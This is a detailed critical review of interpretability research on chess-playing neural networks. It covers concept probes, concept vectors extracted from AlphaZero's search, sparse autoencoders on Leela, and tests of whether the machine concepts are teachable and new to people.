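The researchers tested six concepts, including control of the centre, knight outposts (squares deep in enemy territory where a pawn protects the knight) and advancing pawns on one side of the board. They took labelled positions from the Strategic Test Suite, which has 1,500 positions made by experts, and probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 in three ways. The first method finds a direction along which positions with the concept score higher than those without. The second is an ordinary linear probe with a yes-or-no answer. The third is a small neural network that takes the activations for the whole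 input.

The first method's best result was 85.68% accuracy, for pawn play in the centre. By layer 15, accuracy for most concepts had dropped to between 50% and 65%, where guessing would give 50%. On the scale McGrath and colleagues used for yes-or-no concepts, this is a fall from about 0.7 to between 0 and 0.3.

The fall is large, but it is not clear that the early layers had learned the concepts. The researchers report no probes of an untrained network or of the raw input, two of the controls in the AlphaZero study. The probes may also have relied on a shortcut, because the input contains the position followed by the network's chosen move. In a position labelled "advancement of a/b/c pawns", the right move is likely to be the advance of such a pawn. If the network chooses it, a probe can identify the label from an early layer that simply records the move. Later layers need to judge the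 move and may not need as exact a record of it.

Even if the early layers do represent the concepts, a fall in a linear probe's accuracy doesn't prove that the later layers have lost the information, as Pálsson and Björnsson's compression experiment showed. Lomasov and colleagues' neural probe could in principle have settled the matter by finding information that the linear probes missed, but its accuracy also fell in the later layers.

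But this probe was weak everywhere. For pawn play in the centre, it scored 66.77%, compared with 81.83% for the linear probe. Its formula allows it to imitate the linear probe almost exactly, so with enough data and good training it should have done at least as well. The shortfall is probably due to a lack of data, since the six concepts share fewer than 1,500 positions. Because the probe missed information that the linear probe could read in an early layer, its results are not good evidence of what the late layers contain.

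The information could also have moved to other positions in the input, where a transformer can store facts about the board. The first two methods, both linear, would miss it there because they read only the activations from which the network produces its evaluation of the move.

### Chess960 and the word "alien"

Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the back-rank pieces in the starting position, making memorised openings useless. Experts rated above 2200 labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The AlphaZero probes were never tested this way, though such a test is valuable because a probe that relies on something that merely accompanies a concept in ordinary chess should fail when the setup changes.

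Accuracy drops by 10–20%, according to the abstract. In the detailed results, the drops for probes trained on ordinary chess and tested on Chess960 are smaller, ranging from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averaging 7.6.

| Concept | Linear probe, ordinary chess | Same method, tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advance of a/b/c pawns | 76.99% | 72.50% |
| Advance of f/g/h pawns | 77.24% | 70.41% |
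| Control of the centre | 70.62% | 69.17% |
| Knight outposts | 79.60% | 67.92% |
| Open files and diagonals | 72.86% | 63.33% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 81.83% | 72.57% |

If each test used 40 positions with the concept and 40 without, the standard error of a single Chess960 figure is about 5 points, so no single drop is very reliable. But accuracy fell for all six concepts with all three methods, so the overall decline is probably real. The researchers take it as a sign that the network memorised patterns instead of understanding concepts. Part of the decline may come from the probes, which learned from positions that other experts had chosen and labelled. The linear probes still did much better than guessing on unfamiliar positions, which suggests that they detected something more general than standard set-ups.

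The network's play is better evidence of memorised patterns because it can be measured directly, without a probe. Its rating falls from about 2750 in ordinary chess towards amateur level in Chess960.

Lomasov and colleagues' broadest claim is that a network becomes less human as it becomes better at chess. But their experiment compares early and late layers of one finished network, and a late layer isn't a stronger player the way a later training checkpoint is. Supporting the claim would require comparing weaker and stronger networks, such as AlphaZero's checkpoints, which mostly suggest the opposite.

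Studies of other networks also give little evidence that stronger play displaces human concepts. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a transformer design that added more than 100 Elo points to Leela's strength. Networks of this design contain features that match forks and pins, alongside less familiar patterns. In the older Leela network, the late layers favour safe moves over aggressive ones. Chess players would recognise this tendency, which sometimes makes the network miss a win.

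Some of the newest work examines the Maia networks, which imitate people at a chosen level of skill. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) finds that Maia-3 relies on deeper layers when it imitates stronger players, and compares this with the finding that human experts plan further ahead than weaker players. *Playing Dumb* (2026) combines concept probes with interventions on the earlier Maia-2. Both networks learned from human games, so they can't confirm that human ideas arise without human data. But if deeper layers help to imitate stronger players, what a network computes in its deeper layers does not necessarily depart from human chess.

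A late layer could be called "alien" if it contained ideas that help the network win and that no chess player has. A probe can no longer detect six familiar concepts there, but this is weak evidence that the layer contains such ideas. To show that they exist, researchers would have to find them in the activations and demonstrate that they are useful.

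## Extracting concept vectors from AlphaZero's search

A probe can only find an idea that someone has already turned into a function or a set of labels. It therefore cannot find ideas that only a machine has, because nobody can label positions by an idea they lack. McGrath and colleagues acknowledged in their preprint that they could overlook concepts missing from their list, and they added two simple analyses that need no labels.

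### Factors without labels

One of these was non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers with a small set of recurring patterns. Each layer of AlphaZero's network holds 256 activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers looked for 36 patterns per layer, called factors, whose weighted sums come close to the activations on every square:

Z ≈ ΩF, with no negative numbers in Ω or F

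Each row of Z holds the 256 activations for one square in one position. Each row of F is a factor, and Ω holds the weight of every factor on every square. The researchers chose Ω and F to minimise the squared error between ΩF and Z over 10,000 positions. Since no entry in these matrices can be negative, factors can only add to one another. To see what a factor might stand for, they drew its 64 weights on the board together with the pieces.

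Some of the 720 factors were easy to recognise. A few mark the squares that pieces can reach along diagonals. Those in the first layer cover moves of at most three squares, and only towards the upper right of the board. The network computes the rest over several layers, which fits the gradual rise in the probe scores for threats. A factor in layer 3 counts how many enemy pieces can move to each square, which would be useful for judging exchanges. Another seems to mark good moves, such as capturing an undefended queen.

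Most factors in the later layers remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that late activations for a square may no longer describe that square, or that the factors may be too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier layers. They also consider their interpretations of the recognisable factors provisional until they are tested quantitatively.

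The other analysis measured how individual activations vary with the pieces on each square, over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. Some activations carry the placement of pieces from the first layers to the last, which the network's copying makes possible. The correlations can mislead. One first-layer activation detects a pattern of pieces on d3, e3 and f3, but it also correlates with rooks on a1 and a8, corners it has no access to. The correlation arises because the pattern occurs mostly in openings, when rooks are usually still on their starting squares.

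Neither analysis is well suited to finding new ideas. Factorisation keeps whatever accounts for most of the activations, which may have little to do with why the program prefers one move to another. It also treats each position separately, whereas a plan extends over many moves.

### From a search tree to a vector

Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own preferences in place of labels. If an idea explains why the search settles on one line, its presence should differ between that line and the rejected ones. They call such an idea a dynamic concept, because it appears in a sequence of positions. Their method has five steps:

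1. Run the search from a position and follow the best move for each side. This gives the preferred rollout.
2. Take an inferior rollout from the same tree, with a value at least 0.20 lower, a visit count 10% lower, or both.
3. Repeat step 2 from positions further along the preferred rollout, so that inferior rollouts branch off at several depths.
4. Feed the positions on all these lines to the network and record the activations at one layer.
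5. Find the vector with the smallest weights that scores the preferred rollout at least as high as every inferior one, at every depth.

The gap in step 2 excludes cases where AlphaZero chose more or less arbitrarily between equally good lines. A value v corresponds to an average score of (1 + v)/2, so a gap of 0.20 is worth a tenth of a point per game. In step 3, the last branch point normally comes five plies before the end of the preferred rollout, which keeps the comparisons reasonably long. With the extra rollouts, fewer vectors fit, which should reduce noise and make a vector less likely to mix several ideas.

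For one inferior rollout, step 5 amounts to the following problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every depth t

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations t plies into the preferred and the inferior rollout. As with the probes' penalty, keeping ‖v‖₁ small pushes most of the weights to zero. The researchers use this sparsity to implement the "unit" in their definition of a concept. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. The researchers solved it with CVXPY, a Python library for such problems.

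For an idea that concerns only the player to move, they applied the inequality at every second depth. This makes sense because the network receives consecutive positions from opposite players' perspectives. They looked for new concepts in layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, and layer 23, in the policy head, because AlphaZero's games produce more varied activations there than human games do.

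Schut and colleagues distinguish active planning, which aims for something such as more active pieces, from prophylactic planning, which aims to avoid something such as the loss of a piece. In a prophylactic plan, the concept is stronger in the inferior line, so they reverse the inequality.

Reversing the inequalities only changes the sign of the solution. If v satisfies the reversed inequalities, then −v satisfies the original ones, and its weights are just as small. The optimisation therefore can't determine whether a plan pursues one thing or avoids its opposite, so people have to judge that from the positions.

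### A worked example and a missing margin

Suppose a layer had only three activations and each of the two lines was three plies long. The last two columns of the table show how much higher the preferred line scores than the inferior one under a given vector.

| Depth | Preferred line | Inferior line | Difference | Gap with v = (1, 0, 0) | Gap with v = (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 2) | 1 | 3 |
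| 2 | (2, 3, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 2, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | (4, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 2) | (2, −1, 0) | 2 | 1 |

Both vectors give the preferred line a higher score at every depth. The weights of (1, 1, 1) add up to 3 and those of (1, 0, 0) to 1, so the method would choose (1, 0, 0). The first activation is enough to separate the lines. Neither the second nor the third could do so alone, because each is higher in the inferior line at one of the depths.

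However, the vector (0, 0, 0) is an even smaller solution. It gives every position a score of 0, so the two lines tie at every depth, which the ≥ sign allows. Since no vector has smaller weights, the problem as written always has this meaningless answer.

The usual way to exclude the zero vector is to require a margin, such as making the preferred line score at least 1 higher. With that margin, the best solution in the example is (1, 0, 0). A margin of 2 would give (2, 0, 0), which points in the same direction, so the size of the margin doesn't matter. The preprint and the main text of the journal article print the inequalities without a margin or any other normalisation. Fixing the length of the vector would also exclude zero, but the problem would no longer be convex, so the researchers more likely used a margin. The margin could apply only after the two lines split, because they contain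 the same positions before that.

Even after a margin rules out the zero vector, too many other vectors fit. Suppose the preferred rollout is ten plies long and one inferior rollout leaves it at each permitted depth. That gives at most 60 inequalities, while a vector for layer 19 has 16,384 weights. With so many more weights than inequalities, some vector will almost always satisfy them all, even if the differences between the lines are pure noise. The smallest such vector never needs more non-zero weights than there are inequalities, so it may depend on only a few dozen activations. Success on the lines that produced a vector is therefore no evidence that it represents an idea. That evidence has to come from other positions. Schut and colleagues later discarded most of their vectors after testing whether the concepts were teachable and new.

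### Tests on known concepts

Schut and colleagues first checked the optimisation on concepts that people can already label. For a concept found in single positions, they used positions with and without the concept in place of the preferred and inferior lines. They then counted how often the inequalities held on data they had not used to find the vector. At layer 19, the inequalities held 99% of the time for concepts about pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts.

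A random direction would satisfy about half of these comparisons. If 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect result, the three figures become 0.98, 0.84 and 0.52. The method therefore works very well for pieces and strategic themes but only moderately for Stockfish's concepts.

Scores for the Stockfish concepts also vary widely around their average, and some are 0. This is odd, because even a vector unrelated to the concept should get about half the comparisons right. Perhaps the optimisation returned the zero vector for these concepts and the test did not count ties. Whatever the cause, a score of 0 more likely means that the fitting failed than that the network lacks the concept.

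The method needs little data. About ten examples were enough for some concepts, whereas McGrath and colleagues used up to 100,000 positions for each probe. This comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because many of the probes had to predict a concept's numerical value, which is harder than putting two positions in the right order. Needing little data still matters, because a single search tree provides only a few lines to learn from.

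This validation shows that the optimisation can find a direction for an idea when the examples share it, but its main limitation is that people had sorted those examples. In the search for new concepts, the examples are sorted by AlphaZero's preferences instead, and the program may prefer a line for several reasons at once.

### Pushing activations along a vector

The validation so far shows only that a concept can be read from the activations. To test whether the network also responds to it, Schut and colleagues used a method they call amplification. While the network worked on puzzles, they pushed its activations along the vectors for known themes, then ran the remaining layers. The network solved more puzzles as a result.

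This is stronger evidence than the probes could provide. McGrath and colleagues had feared that such interventions might put the network into an unrealistic state. If the change had done only that, the network's moves should usually have become worse. An improvement is hard to explain unless the later layers respond appropriately to the direction.

It is harder to show that the network uses the particular theme the vector is named after. A vector for a strategic theme might simply make the network more aggressive, as Sandmann and colleagues' steering of Leela's network seems to have done, and so help it solve puzzles of any kind. The best evidence that the network uses the theme would be a larger improvement on puzzles with that theme than on puzzles with other themes.

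### A graph of 791 concepts

A newly found vector has no name. To get some idea of what it means, Schut and colleagues fitted a graph connecting the new vectors to those for Stockfish's concepts and strategic themes. An arrow, or edge, from one concept to another has a positive or negative weight, which depends on how strongly the two are related and how often they occur together.

Schut and colleagues use the graph to interpret one of the concepts they taught to a grandmaster. The concept has a positive edge to White's space and a negative edge from it. They take this to mean that the plan increases White's space, which is easier when White starts with little. The edges to and from recapturing a piece are both positive, possibly because the plan wins back material later in the line.

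These explanations are plausible, but a different result would have been just as easy to explain. If the edge from space had been positive, the researchers could have said that the plan works only for a player who already has enough space. Since they explained the signs after seeing them, the graph doesn't test their interpretation. It could have been a test if they had first used the example positions to predict which edges would appear.

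The full graph is also very dense, with 180,609 of 625,681 possible edges (29%). The second number is 791 squared, which implies 791 concepts with an average of about 228 outgoing edges each. With so many connections, knowing that an idea is linked to the concept of space, for example, is not very informative. Some edges are probably redundant, since most of Stockfish's terms come in several versions.

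Keeping only the heaviest edges makes the graph readable, but it can't provide a name for a concept that has none. If a concept is really new, its links to old concepts will describe it indirectly at best. Schut and colleagues offer the graph only as a starting point for understanding what they found.

### One straight direction for one plan

The method assumes that AlphaZero stores a concept along a single direction in its activations and that this direction involves few of them. The validation on known concepts gives some support to the first assumption, since such directions worked well for pieces and strategic themes, but it can't show how many unknown concepts have a more complicated form.

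The preference for few activations has a drawback here, as it did for the probes. An idea that can occur anywhere on the board, such as an attack on a weak pawn, may need weights on many squares, but a vector from a single search tree will tend to include only the squares that mattered in that game. The vector may then fail when the same idea arises on the other side of the board. This may be one reason that some of the vectors, as Schut and colleagues report, apply to only a single position.

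The method also uses one concept to explain each plan, although a plan may involve several. Suppose a plan first gains space and then attacks the king. If the preferred line has more space only at the first depth and a stronger attack only at the second, neither concept alone can satisfy both inequalities. If one activation represents each concept, the differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the smallest vector that separates the lines by a margin of 1 is (1, 1). The optimisation would return this mixture as a single concept. Adding more inferior rollouts wouldn't help if the plan depends on both ideas.

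A vector might also represent only that one side is doing better. AlphaZero chooses a line because the network and the search rate its positions more highly, so a direction that tracked this rating would satisfy most of the inequalities for almost any plan. Layer 19 feeds directly into the value head, so it must contain information about the rating. The method looks for the smallest vector that works, which will often depend on details of the particular lines instead of the general rating. But the inequalities don't rule out a vector that mostly measures who is winning.

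### Sparse autoencoders on chess networks

Many researchers now look for unlabelled concepts with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks trained to rebuild another network's activations from a limited number of ingredients. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which applies them to models of chess and Othello, gives the form

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

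where x is a list of activations, each dᵢ is a fixed direction called a feature, and b is a constant. The coefficients f₁, f₂ and so on are never negative, and only a few differ from zero for any given x. The training finds the directions and the coefficients together.

A sparse autoencoder resembles matrix factorisation, but it can use far more features because only a few have to be active at once. Schut and colleagues use convex optimisation to find a direction that involves few activations, whereas each of an autoencoder's features can involve all of them, as long as few features are active in the same place. An autoencoder therefore suits an idea that the network has spread over many activations. However, it finds features that help to rebuild the activations, and these may not explain why the program prefers one line to another.

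Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, combined the two approaches on a Leela Chess Zero network. The autoencoder receives the activations for a starting position together with those for a later position, taken from either the preferred or an inferior line. Its features fall into a common set c and a differentiating set d, and the training includes this penalty:

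‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The plus and minus signs mark the preferred and inferior lines, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The left-hand term pushes the common features to be equal in both lines. The right-hand term penalises any differentiating feature that is active in both, so those features should describe how the lines differ.

The features barely distinguish positions in preferred lines from positions in inferior ones. Poupart trained a linear probe to make this distinction from the features and measured its success by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. With equal numbers of both kinds, random guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored 0.566 with the differentiating features, 0.537 with the common ones and 0.578 with both. Poupart writes that the common features did better, but their reported score is lower. Some features seem to represent familiar ideas, such as threats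 by a rook or the protection of pieces, though Poupart picked these examples by hand.

The low scores do not rule out the possibility that a concept vector might only measure who is winning. If a simple direction separated good lines from bad ones in every kind of position, Poupart's probe should have found it more easily, unless the autoencoder had lost that information. But the probe judged positions one at a time, while the inequalities in Schut and colleagues' method compare two lines from the same starting position, which is an easier task.

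Lin and colleagues describe a newer Leela network in much more detail. They trained sparse approximations of its modules on 800 million squares, the equivalent of 12.5 million positions. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. Features from non-attention modules averaged 4.15 and those from attention modules 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons. The researchers also wrote rules for some features and compared each rule with the squares where the feature was active.

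| What the feature seems to mark | Active squares that fit the rule (precision) | Squares fitting the rule on which it is active (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A threat of checkmate by the enemy queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The simple features match their rules almost perfectly, but the tactical ones match much less well. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to features being more specific than the rules. The feature for mate threats, for example, may respond only to certain kinds of threat. Its precision was 67%, so a third of the squares on which it was active did not fit the rule. Some of those activations may be weak and have little effect, but the rule is at best an approximate description of the feature.

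Lin and colleagues also changed features to see how the network's choice of moves would change. In one position, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, slightly less than it gives a quieter pawn capture. When the researchers switched off the feature that detects White's pawn on g2, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6%. Removing the pawn from the board raised it to 91.7%. They conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence.

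In the same position, they copied a feature for the reach of an enemy rook onto h7, as if the rook protected the pawn there. The probability of checkmate fell to 9.3%, as expected if the network uses the feature to judge whether Black can recapture. This result connects a nameable idea with a particular move more closely than an improvement over a set of puzzles can. But it is a case study, and the method takes a lot of work for each position.

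Autoencoders have been less useful for finding ideas that people lack. Lin and colleagues verified only features they could write a rule for, so people must already have had those ideas. They suggest that the features they can't interpret may come from errors in the approximation, from ideas that don't fit a single direction, or from their own limited understanding of the board. A new chess idea would look much like these features to them, so researchers need a test that can pick it out without their having to name it first.

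## Selecting concepts that are teachable and new

Many of the vectors extracted from AlphaZero's search trees represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To discard these without naming the ideas, Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero learned late, that a weaker network could learn from examples, and that fit AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

### Positions on which two versions disagree

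Before computing any vectors, Schut and colleagues filtered the positions from AlphaZero's games. They kept only those in which the final network and an older version gave their highest prior to different moves. They report in their preprint that the older version came from step 512,000 of training and was 75 Elo points weaker. This first filter left 3,974 positions from 1,308 games.

A network halfway through training already evaluates material and king safety well. If it chooses a different move from the final network, the position may depend on something harder to learn. But an idea that AlphaZero learns late can still be familiar to people, who may have learned ideas in a different order.

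Some disagreements may also not reflect any concept, because two versions from one run could favour different but equally good moves, as separate training runs did in the Ruy Lopez. The required gap between the preferred and inferior lines only partly guards against this, because the inferior line doesn't have to start with the older version's move.

### Teaching a weaker network

The second filter tests whether a concept is teachable. The researchers first look for prototypes, positions that exemplify the concept. A position counts as a prototype if the search's preferred line scores at least as high on the concept vector as an inferior line at every depth.

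A vector can pass this test because of an accidental detail. Press and Golubev found that language models often use such details to explain chess moves, such as Black having a pawn on d6. To catch these explanations, they add near misses, which are positions from lines that begin with the right move but lose the advantage through a later mistake. The pawn is usually still on d6 in these positions, so it can't explain the advantage. Schut and colleagues instead rely on a student network. If the prototypes share only an accidental detail, studying some of them shouldn't help the student much with the others.

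The student is an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, and the final network is the teacher. To find a student that understands chess but not the concept, the researchers measure how often the two prefer the same move:

overlap = (1/N) Σ 1[argmax πₛ(xᵢ) = argmax πₜ(xᵢ)]

Here πₛ and πₜ are the student's and teacher's priors, and argmax gives the move with the highest probability. The bracket is 1 if the two moves match and 0 if they don't, and the sum runs over N prototypes. The researchers choose the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2.

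They then divide the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, and adjust the student's parameters to reduce the following quantity on the training set:

loss = Σ KL(πₜ(xᵢ), πₛ(xᵢ)), where KL(πₜ, πₛ) = Σₘ πₜ(m) · ln(πₜ(m) / πₛ(m))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is 0 when the student gives every move m the same probability as the teacher. In this invented example, the teacher gives three legal moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

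| Stage | Student's probabilities | Divergence | Same first choice as the teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.63 | No |
| During training | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.21 | No |
| After training | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.10 | Yes |

By the second row, the divergence has fallen by two-thirds, but the student still ranks the wrong move first. The final score is the overlap on the test set, so only changes in the student's top move affect it.

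The student learns from the teacher's prior, not from its search results. It would therefore learn little from a plan that even the final network finds only by searching, although the researchers used search to extract the concept vectors.

### What the student learned

A student might improve by studying any of a much stronger player's moves, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues therefore trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, with the teacher's moves as answers, and tested both students on the concept positions and the random ones. In the examples they plot, the students started from the checkpoint at 16k training steps.

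The student that studied a concept's prototypes improved more than the student that studied random positions, both on new examples of the concept and on random positions. The larger gain on random positions is harder to interpret. If a concept were narrow knowledge, lessons on it should help mainly with its own examples. The prototypes may be better teaching material in general, perhaps because their best moves are clearer. The researchers write that prototypes of a random vector would lead to no improvement, which seems too strong, since even the student that studied random positions improved.

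They also report that the student learned efficiently. After 50 epochs (passes through a small set of prototypes), it matched the teacher on the concept's test positions as often as a checkpoint with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. At 4,096 positions per step, that is 41 million to about a billion positions. But the student received the teacher's answers, whereas AlphaZero had to discover them, and the comparison covers only positions that exemplify one concept. The preprint's appendix gives the number of epochs as 5, but its main text and the journal article say 50.

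According to the researchers, testing on unseen prototypes rules out memorisation. It does rule out memorising exact positions, but two positions a few moves apart in the same game can be nearly identical and call for the same plan. A random split could put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Keeping all positions from a game in the same set would prevent this.

This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The article attributes this to the rule for choosing a student, which required an overlap with the teacher below 0.2, rather than to students failing to learn. That is puzzling, because an untrained network choosing among some 30 legal moves would agree with the teacher far less than 20% of the time, so some checkpoint should qualify for almost any concept unless the researchers excluded the earliest ones. The main text does not state how much a student had to improve for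 a concept to pass.

Because so many vectors were rejected, even a small chance of a useless one passing would matter. If one useless vector in a hundred passed by chance, about 10 would get through among 1,000 vectors that were nearly all useless, making up a large part of the 24 survivors.

### Counting directions in AlphaZero's games and human games

The third filter tests whether a concept is new. Before applying it to individual concepts, the researchers compared the rank of the activations on AlphaZero's games with the rank of those on grandmaster games. Rank is the number of independent directions that a set of points covers.

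If a layer had only two activations, each position would be a point on a plane. Human positions at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) would all lie on one line through the origin. That line would be their span, the set of points reachable by scaling the positions and adding them together, and their rank would be 1. If AlphaZero's positions were at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2), no single line through the origin would contain them, so their span would be the whole plane and their rank would be 2. A concept vector (1, −1) would score 0 on every human position but −1 on AlphaZero's third one, so it would represent a difference that never appears in the human games.

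The researchers informally treat rank as "a proxy for the number of concepts". They sampled 17,184 positions from each source and ran them through AlphaZero's network.

| Where | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 (end of the main body) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 (value head) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 (value head) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
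| Layer 23 (policy head) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 8,269 directions and human games span 7,857, so at least 412 of AlphaZero's directions lie outside the human span. At layer 23, AlphaZero's games cover 227 more directions than human games. The table doesn't show how much the two spans overlap, and human games may also cover many directions that AlphaZero's games do not.

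The researchers used more positions than any layer has activations, so that the sample size would not limit the rank. This is necessary but may not be enough, because the human rank at layer 19 is less than half the maximum and more games could still raise it. Many millions of human games have been recorded, and a few hundred of them would contain 17,184 positions. It would help to know whether the ranks were still rising as the sample grew, and how much they differ between two separate samples of human games. If that difference were also around 400, the gap at layer 19 would mean little.

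Rank also gives every direction the same weight. If the third human position in the example moved from (3, 3) to (3, 3.01), the human rank would rise to 2 as well. Software that computes rank ignores differences below some tolerance, but a direction just above it counts as much as one that dominates every game. Many of the extra directions could therefore reflect small effects of unusual piece placements.

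### What the input comparison can rule out

Schut and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. AlphaZero's games are longer than human games, so they might reach a wider range of positions, which could raise the rank throughout the network without any new ideas. The researchers argue that AlphaZero's games would then also have a higher rank at the input. Their rank there is slightly lower, 728 against 730 for human games, so the researchers attribute the extra directions in later layers to something else.

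This reply is weaker than it looks, because the ranks of both samples seem to be close to a ceiling at the input. The twelve grids that show the pieces on the current board contain 12 × 64 = 768 numbers. Pawns can't stand on the first or last row, which leaves 736 numbers that can vary. The ranks of 730 and 728 suggest that rank at the input reflects little more than the current board, and that nearly every kind of piece appears on nearly every square in both samples. Two large samples would then have almost equal ranks even if one contained far more varied combinations of pieces.

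The network responds to combinations of pieces, so two samples whose inputs have the same rank can produce activations of different rank. Suppose the input has two yes-or-no entries, a for a rook on h5 and b for a king on c2. One sample contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other also contains (1, 1). Both have rank 2. Now let a layer copy a and b and add a third activation, ReLU(a + b − 1), which is positive only when both pieces are on those squares. The first sample gives (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which still have rank 2. The second also gives (1, 1, 1), and this new combination raises its rank to 3.

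Such a combination might be an important pattern or just two pieces that happened to stand on those squares. The rank comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that AlphaZero's games produce activations that the sampled human games do not, but much weaker evidence that those activations represent ideas.

### The novelty score

To test individual concepts, the researchers use singular value decomposition. This method finds perpendicular directions for a set of activations, in order of how much of the activations each accounts for. They then try to rebuild a concept vector v from the first k directions of the human games and from the first k of AlphaZero's:

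novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

Here uᵢʰ and uᵢᵃ are the directions from the human games and from AlphaZero's games. The coefficients βᵢ and γᵢ are chosen to bring each sum as close as possible to v. Each half of the formula is the squared length of the part of v that the sum misses, so a positive score means that AlphaZero's directions rebuild the concept more accurately than the human ones. The article takes these directions from the matrix it calls U. But the matrix being decomposed has one row per position, so the vectors in U have one entry per position and can't be compared with v. The labels U and V are probably swapped.

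Suppose a layer has three activations. The human directions, in order, are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and AlphaZero's are (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0).

| Concept vector | k | Left over with human directions | Left over with AlphaZero's | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.28 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 2 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

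The researchers accept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions rebuild its vector better than the human directions do at every k they try, where k is the number of directions used. They would keep the first vector and reject the second, even though AlphaZero's two directions rebuild both perfectly. They use the same k for both sources because AlphaZero's games yield more directions, so using all of them would favour AlphaZero.

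The rule requires AlphaZero's directions to rebuild a concept better than the human directions do each time, but the margin can be small. A concept that the human directions rebuild almost perfectly can therefore still pass. "Novel" here means closer to AlphaZero's games than to human ones, so a concept that passes may also appear in human play.

AlphaZero's directions also have an advantage in the novelty test, because the researchers extracted every vector from positions in AlphaZero's games. Even a vector for a familiar idea may rely on activations that are common in those games. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025) examines a related problem with pictures of simple shapes. When red objects are often triangles, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" become entangled. A chess vector could likewise mix a well-known idea with a type of position that AlphaZero often reaches,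 and pass the test because of the position type. The researchers could check for this by extracting familiar concepts from AlphaZero's games in the same way and counting how many pass.

The teachability test removed most of the candidate concepts, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of those that remained. Of 1,000 original candidates, the first test would leave 24 and the second about 17.

### Whether the surviving concepts are new to people

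The novelty score represents human knowledge by the activations that AlphaZero's network produces on human games. This network was trained only on AlphaZero's own games, so it may have no direction for some ideas that people use. It could also produce similar activations for two positions from human games when a grandmaster would see an important difference between them. Running the human games and AlphaZero's games through a network trained on human play, such as one of the Maia networks, would show whether AlphaZero's games still cover more directions in that network's activations.

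Even a complete record of human games would leave out much of what players know. A grandmaster may reject an idea as too risky, or see it only in analysis after the game. In Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger argues that people often know a concept and notice it in a position but don't play the move because they miss something later in the line. Weighing several ideas can also be harder than finding them. On this view, AlphaZero may play such moves more often because it calculates better, and people may already know the idea behind them.

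This objection seriously challenges the claim that the concepts are new, but it matters less to Schut and colleagues, who also count new uses of familiar knowledge as superhuman. They accept that a concept from AlphaZero may be closely related to known ones, such as sacrificing material for long-term compensation, but argue that it can still be new if it applies to kinds of position that players would normally approach differently. They add that describing any concept in words makes it sound familiar, because words already refer to familiar ideas.

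That point about language is fair, but it also makes the claim of novelty hard to refute. If a grandmaster recognised an idea, the researchers could reply that only its general description was familiar. They used a numerical score to avoid such disputes, which are about what players understand, but the score measures what occurs in games.

### Whether a network's learning predicts a person's

A student's improvement on the teachability test also doesn't show, by itself, that a concept would be useful to a grandmaster. The students in the plotted examples came from step 16,000, when AlphaZero still misjudged the value of the pieces, so they could benefit from ideas that any club player knows. The first filter makes this less likely by selecting positions that even a much stronger version played differently.

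The student network also learns in a way that no person can. It has the same design as the teacher, receives a probability for every legal move, and can adjust all its parameters after each lesson. The researchers choose prototype positions using a direction in the teacher's activations, and a student from the same training run may already have a similar direction. A person might see nothing in common among those positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that what is teachable to a network may differ from what is teachable to people.

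Press and Golubev provide some evidence on how well an automatic test of chess ideas agrees with human judgement. They score an explanation by whether its motifs separate good positions from bad ones on boards the explainer has not seen. Fifteen titled players then chose between pairs of explanations without seeing the scores. They preferred the higher-scoring explanation in 60.8% of 232 choices (95% confidence interval 49.8% to 71.5%), so the overall preference is barely distinguishable from chance.

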